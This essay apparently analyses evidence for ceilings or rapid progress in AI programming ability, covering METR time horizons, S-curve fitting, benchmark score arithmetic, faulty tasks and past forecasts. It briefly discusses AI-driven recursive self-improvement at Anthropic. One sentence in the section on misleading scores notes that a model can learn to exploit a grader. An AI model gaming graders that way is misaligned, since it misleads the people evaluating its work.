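Newer models also do better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes the model the likely cause, but the study was only a pilot, and its task had a quick check because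 the script could be timed.

Different models could explain part of the gap between *TasteVal*, which tested Opus 5.5, and Kirgis and colleagues' study, which appeared three months earlier. METR's scores for test designs rose within a year, which supports this explanation. But model differences can't explain why the latest models still missed Epoch AI's standard in November. The 3SUM algorithm came from an internal research model, so comparing it with results from public models also can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

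The grading also differs. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a ratio of computing costs, Epoch AI's staff applied a minimum standard for employees, and Kirgis and colleagues used the original researchers' verdict. A minimum standard, like ProgramBench's requirement of perfect copies, can hide progress. Epoch AI's study of daily work supports this explanation best, because the average grade was 82%, yet no task counted as a success.

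The result also depends on who the model is compared with. Recruited experts, like the model, are new to the task. Epoch AI's employees already know what their organization wants, and the researchers who judged Kirgis and colleagues' agents had thought about the questions before. A model can therefore outperform the experts in *TasteVal* and still disappoint an employer.

### Is work without a quick check falling behind?

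Todd argues that people confuse models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, because checkability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when checks are slow, but they take longer, and skills that models learn on checkable problems carry over to other work.

One of Todd's examples is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a benchmark from Redwood Research with over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and researchers measure how closely a model's scores agree with theirs. Todd calculates that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. Another example is a test of realistic legal work, where GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 but GPT-6.2 completed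 about 16% by November.

These examples are good evidence against a general standstill, but they are biased toward work that is relatively easy to judge, because a trend can be measured only where somebody has found a way to score it. The argument benchmark is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, and a model could learn to predict what experts will think without being able to produce a good argument. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

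The speed-up Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

Models can speed up research before they can do all of it. METR studied this inside Anthropic in October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its findings. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

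Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These findings are compatible if people still supply some of the judgment that models lack, while models do a growing share of the remaining work.

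In ordinary programming, a test suite can show within minutes that a new payment function gives the right totals, but a team may need years to learn whether the function's design makes later changes easy. People can sometimes make a slow check faster. Before a bank replaces its interest calculation with one written by a model, for example, it can run both on a month of past transactions and ask an accountant to examine every difference. The accountant still has to decide which differences are errors, but each decision can become a test for the model's next attempt.

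## How to judge claims of a ceiling or of rapid progress

People who claim that progress in AI programming is about to stall, or has suddenly sped up, usually cite a chart, a score or a list of successes. Simple arithmetic can show how strongly such evidence supports the claim. People on both sides have also published predictions with dates, so their past forecasts can be checked against what happened.

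### Why early data can't locate a limit

An S-shaped curve rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off at a limit, L. The usual formula is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the curve has reached half its limit and growth begins to slow. An exponential with the same early growth is E(t) = L·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

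S(t) / E(t) = 1 − S(t) / L

An S-curve that has reached 10% of its limit is therefore only 10% below the exponential. The table shows an invented time horizon that starts at one hour, doubles every four months at first and has a limit of 100 hours.

| Months | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 14 | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| 20 | 25 hours | 33 hours |
| 27 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
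| 39 | 90 hours | 900 hours |

Horizon measurements are too imprecise to detect the gap at 14 months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At METR's recent growth rate, horizons would take almost five months to grow from 8 to 20 hours.

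Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. METR had found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. They concede that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a plateau.

The choice of error measure can strongly affect such a fit. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. With horizons measured in minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold adds only 11. Their S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models.

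They also offer a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their model, a system's horizon depends on the quality of the base model multiplied by a factor for its reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. They prove that when such curves start at different times, their product can keep rising steeply until the last one levels off. A forecaster then has to judge whether developers will find another technique as useful as reasoning, and can't determine that by fitting a curve to past horizons.

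### Scores near 100% and scores of zero

It also helps to read a score with a maximum of 100% as an error rate. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, just as a rise from 50% to 75% does, though it looks smaller. If some questions are faulty, the number of errors a model could still correct falls even faster. Lee gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

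| Model | Score | All errors | Errors below a 93.5% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 3.3% |

The score rose by less than four points, while the correctable errors fell by more than half. The second figure assumes that models fail every faulty question, which SWE-bench Verified showed isn't quite true.

Faulty tasks matter even more when people ask for very high reliability. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can succeed on 99% of them at any length. Every model's estimated 99% time horizon would then be zero, as METR (2026) warned in January.

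A score of zero also leaves room for some ability. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tries, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 40 tries, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 7.2%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tries, which gives 7.5%. The zeros on the hardest problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* were therefore weaker evidence of a barrier than they looked. Similarly, a model with no failures in 300 tries could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, which fits METR's estimate that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

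Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the model-task pairs in METR's data had the same result on every run, whereas a statistical model that treated runs as independent predicted about 60%. Suppose the 40 failures were five attempts at each of eight tasks, and attempts at the same task always had the same result. They would then count as only eight independent attempts, and the true share of solvable tasks could be as high as 31%.

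### No scale with equal units

Even accurate measurements may not show whether AI progress is slowing. Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units. Temperature has one, since warming from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same increase as warming from 30 to 31. But if a model's score on a coding test goes from 40% to 50% and then to 60%, nobody knows whether the two gains reflect equal improvements in skill. Nobody knows how skill at answering test questions translates into skill at programming, either. A model that programs better will usually score higher, so scores roughly rank models by programming skill, but a gap in scores can overstate or understate the gap in skill.

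The table shows four invented models. The last column uses METR's formula with a slope of β = 0.757.

| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 68% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 82% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 91% |

Whether the same models show accelerating, steady or slowing progress depends on the unit. Their gains grow when measured in hours (1, 2 and 4), stay constant when measured in doublings, and shrink when measured in success rates (18, 14 and 9 points).

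Lewis shows that treating the time horizon as a measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. The horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so this single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability. Each doubling may not represent an equal gain in ability either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models.

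Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits scores on every benchmark with the same S-shaped function of ability, shifted and stretched for each one, and the distances between models depend on that choice. The set of benchmarks also changes over time. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, researchers were adding many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills these models were best at. In METR's task set, the easiest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are brief actions. Most of the others are longer and probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, steady improvement would look like a sudden speed-up once models reached the longer tasks.

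The two charts that show faster progress from 2024 may therefore share a distortion rather than confirm each other. Lewis considers the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The explanation fits the straight trend on WeirdML, but that is a single test, and Epoch AI attributes the trend to the focus of recent reinforcement learning.

If Lewis is right, nobody can say that AI capability in general is slowing or accelerating, that one release was a bigger leap than another, or that a model is twice as capable as its predecessor. People can still say that a particular measure is growing faster, that one model is better than another, or that a model has solved a problem no earlier model could. They can also make claims in natural units such as hours. For example, METR found that people with Fable 5 matched an eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, though this finding covers only one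 task.

A claim that progress has stopped completely also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If newer models do no better than older ones on a fair test that still has room for improvement, the trend is flat on any scale. A strict ceiling is therefore easier to test than a slowdown, which can appear on one scale and not on another.

Lewis argues that task length has been only loosely connected to economic value, though it may be a natural unit of that value because employers pay for work by the hour. While horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from about 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats.

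### False ceilings and false progress

Success on a test shows that a model can do the task with the tools, attempts and budget it had, but a model that fails may still succeed with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget. A model that solves each problem on 10% of attempts would score about 10% with one attempt per problem, and about 65% with ten independent attempts and a reliable check. Tools can make an even bigger difference. The top score in esoteric languages rose from 11% to 99.7% after researchers let models work as agents.

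A claim that models have hit a ceiling is only as reliable as the strongest attempt to get them to perform well. Testers can check for a false ceiling by adding tools or multiplying the budget by ten. If the score rises, the set-up was limiting the earlier result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex. The absence of a public demonstration is even weaker evidence of a ceiling. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra found no clear case of an agent organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, but thought agents might manage it if someone took enough trouble and spent more on computing than the party seemed worth.

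Claims of rapid progress usually err by overstating what a model can do. With enough attempts, even a weak model will sometimes succeed, and developers can choose which results to publish. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 20 runs will on average be 3.7 points above a typical one.

Higher spending can have a similar effect. Suppose an old agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a new one costs $20 and succeeds 80% of the time. The success rate has improved, but the average cost per solved task has risen from $2 to $25.

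Scores that allow many attempts per problem are most misleading when the grader makes mistakes. If each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, a model that can't solve any of the problems will still pass about 92% of them within 50 attempts. A model that learns to exploit the grader needs far fewer attempts.

Two models can be compared fairly only if both have the same tools, number of attempts and budget. Otherwise, a chart may show a gain for the newer model that the older one would also have made with newer tools.

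### How past forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, so her median forecast implied a doubling roughly every five months. By March 5, she considered the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

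By November, according to Faisal, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is well above Cotra's January median and close to the upper end of her range, but far below 100 hours. Her correction may therefore have gone too far, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Her August review covered ten other predictions, from video games to mathematics. AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, and its progress in mathematics surprised her most. She cautioned that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

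Larger groups have also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of security contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
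| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that agents would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. In July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) pointed out that they were behind. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, mostly agreed but added that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. By then the best score was 74.5%, so the failure rate had fallen by 9% rather than the 46% implied by the forecast.

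This verdict depends partly on how many attempts a model gets at each task. OpenAI's codex-1 reached 83.86% when allowed eight. Some tasks also have faulty tests, and there may be too many of them for a model to reach 85% by solving only the sound tasks. The scenario's broader record was better. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

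The group then revised its forecasts toward faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most optimistic of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

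Redwood Research's forecast also changed direction. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. The author later raised the forecast after several models in a row exceeded expectations, according to Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

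Skeptics have made fewer dated predictions about coding. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered a bet in which one test was whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a nonexpert. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, kept that test in a list of ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost, so Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

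That bet is still open. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to passing the coding test when it made a near-perfect copy of gotree, a program of more than 10,000 lines. But it could run the original program to check its work, whereas the bet requires a model to start from a description and make no mistakes.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged this correct. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this false, on the grounds that counting lines was not a relevant measure. Sharma and Chopra claimed that no amount of iteration could make up for missing training patterns in esoteric languages, but that claim failed within three months.

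The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. A failed forecast from one side is therefore weak evidence that the other side is right.

### Questions to ask of a new claim

1. What kind of problem does the evidence cover, and in what units does the claim measure progress?
2. Could faulty tasks, a lack of hard tasks or a maximum score explain the shape of the trend?
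3. How many independent results support the claim, and how wide is the uncertainty?
4. What tools, attempts and budget did the models have, and did every model have the same ones?
5. Who chose the published results, and could a wrong answer have passed?
6. What result, by what date, would show that the claim is wrong?

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted is a useful ceiling claim to test. It covers tidy software tasks measured in hours, so it can't establish a limit for work that depends on private knowledge. It was also fitted to 15 models, and the newest ones influence it most. METR tested those models with its own agent programs, and better tools might have given longer horizons.

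An S-curve reaches half its limit at the inflection point, so the claim can be checked. METR's revised horizons for o3 and GPT-5, released shortly before and after June 2025, are 2 and 3.6 hours, which implies a limit of roughly 4 to 7 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was above that range, but the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was within it. METR's test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 gave clearer evidence. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is very uncertain because only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, but even the lower end is above the implied limit.

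The version with separate curves for base models and reasoning is harder to refute. Its forecast matched METR's older exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off. Horizons had reached about a work week by November, earlier than Lee expected from the older trend, so the data fit neither forecast well. But Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no major breakthrough occurred, so continued growth can't prove their forecast wrong unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

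Lifland and colleagues give their progress claim a clearer deadline. They forecast that, if nobody deliberately slows development, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. METR's plausible range for the total speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and applying the 80% share to its logarithm gives a speed-up from AI of anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

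"Twice as fast" also requires a scale with equal units, which Lewis says doesn't exist. The supporting calculations are not fully independent, because some start from METR's estimate and others from Anthropic's figures or its employees' reports of their own productivity. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

Lifland and colleagues' earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. If METR's estimate were ten times as likely to appear with a real speed-up of this size as with a smaller one, it would raise a starting probability of 4% only to 29%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that their model was probably wrong. That is reasonable if they had other grounds to doubt it, and they do cite other evidence. The forecast concerns AI research at a leading company, where models can run many experiments.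 Even if it comes true, it wouldn't by itself show that a model can change a bank's undocumented COBOL.
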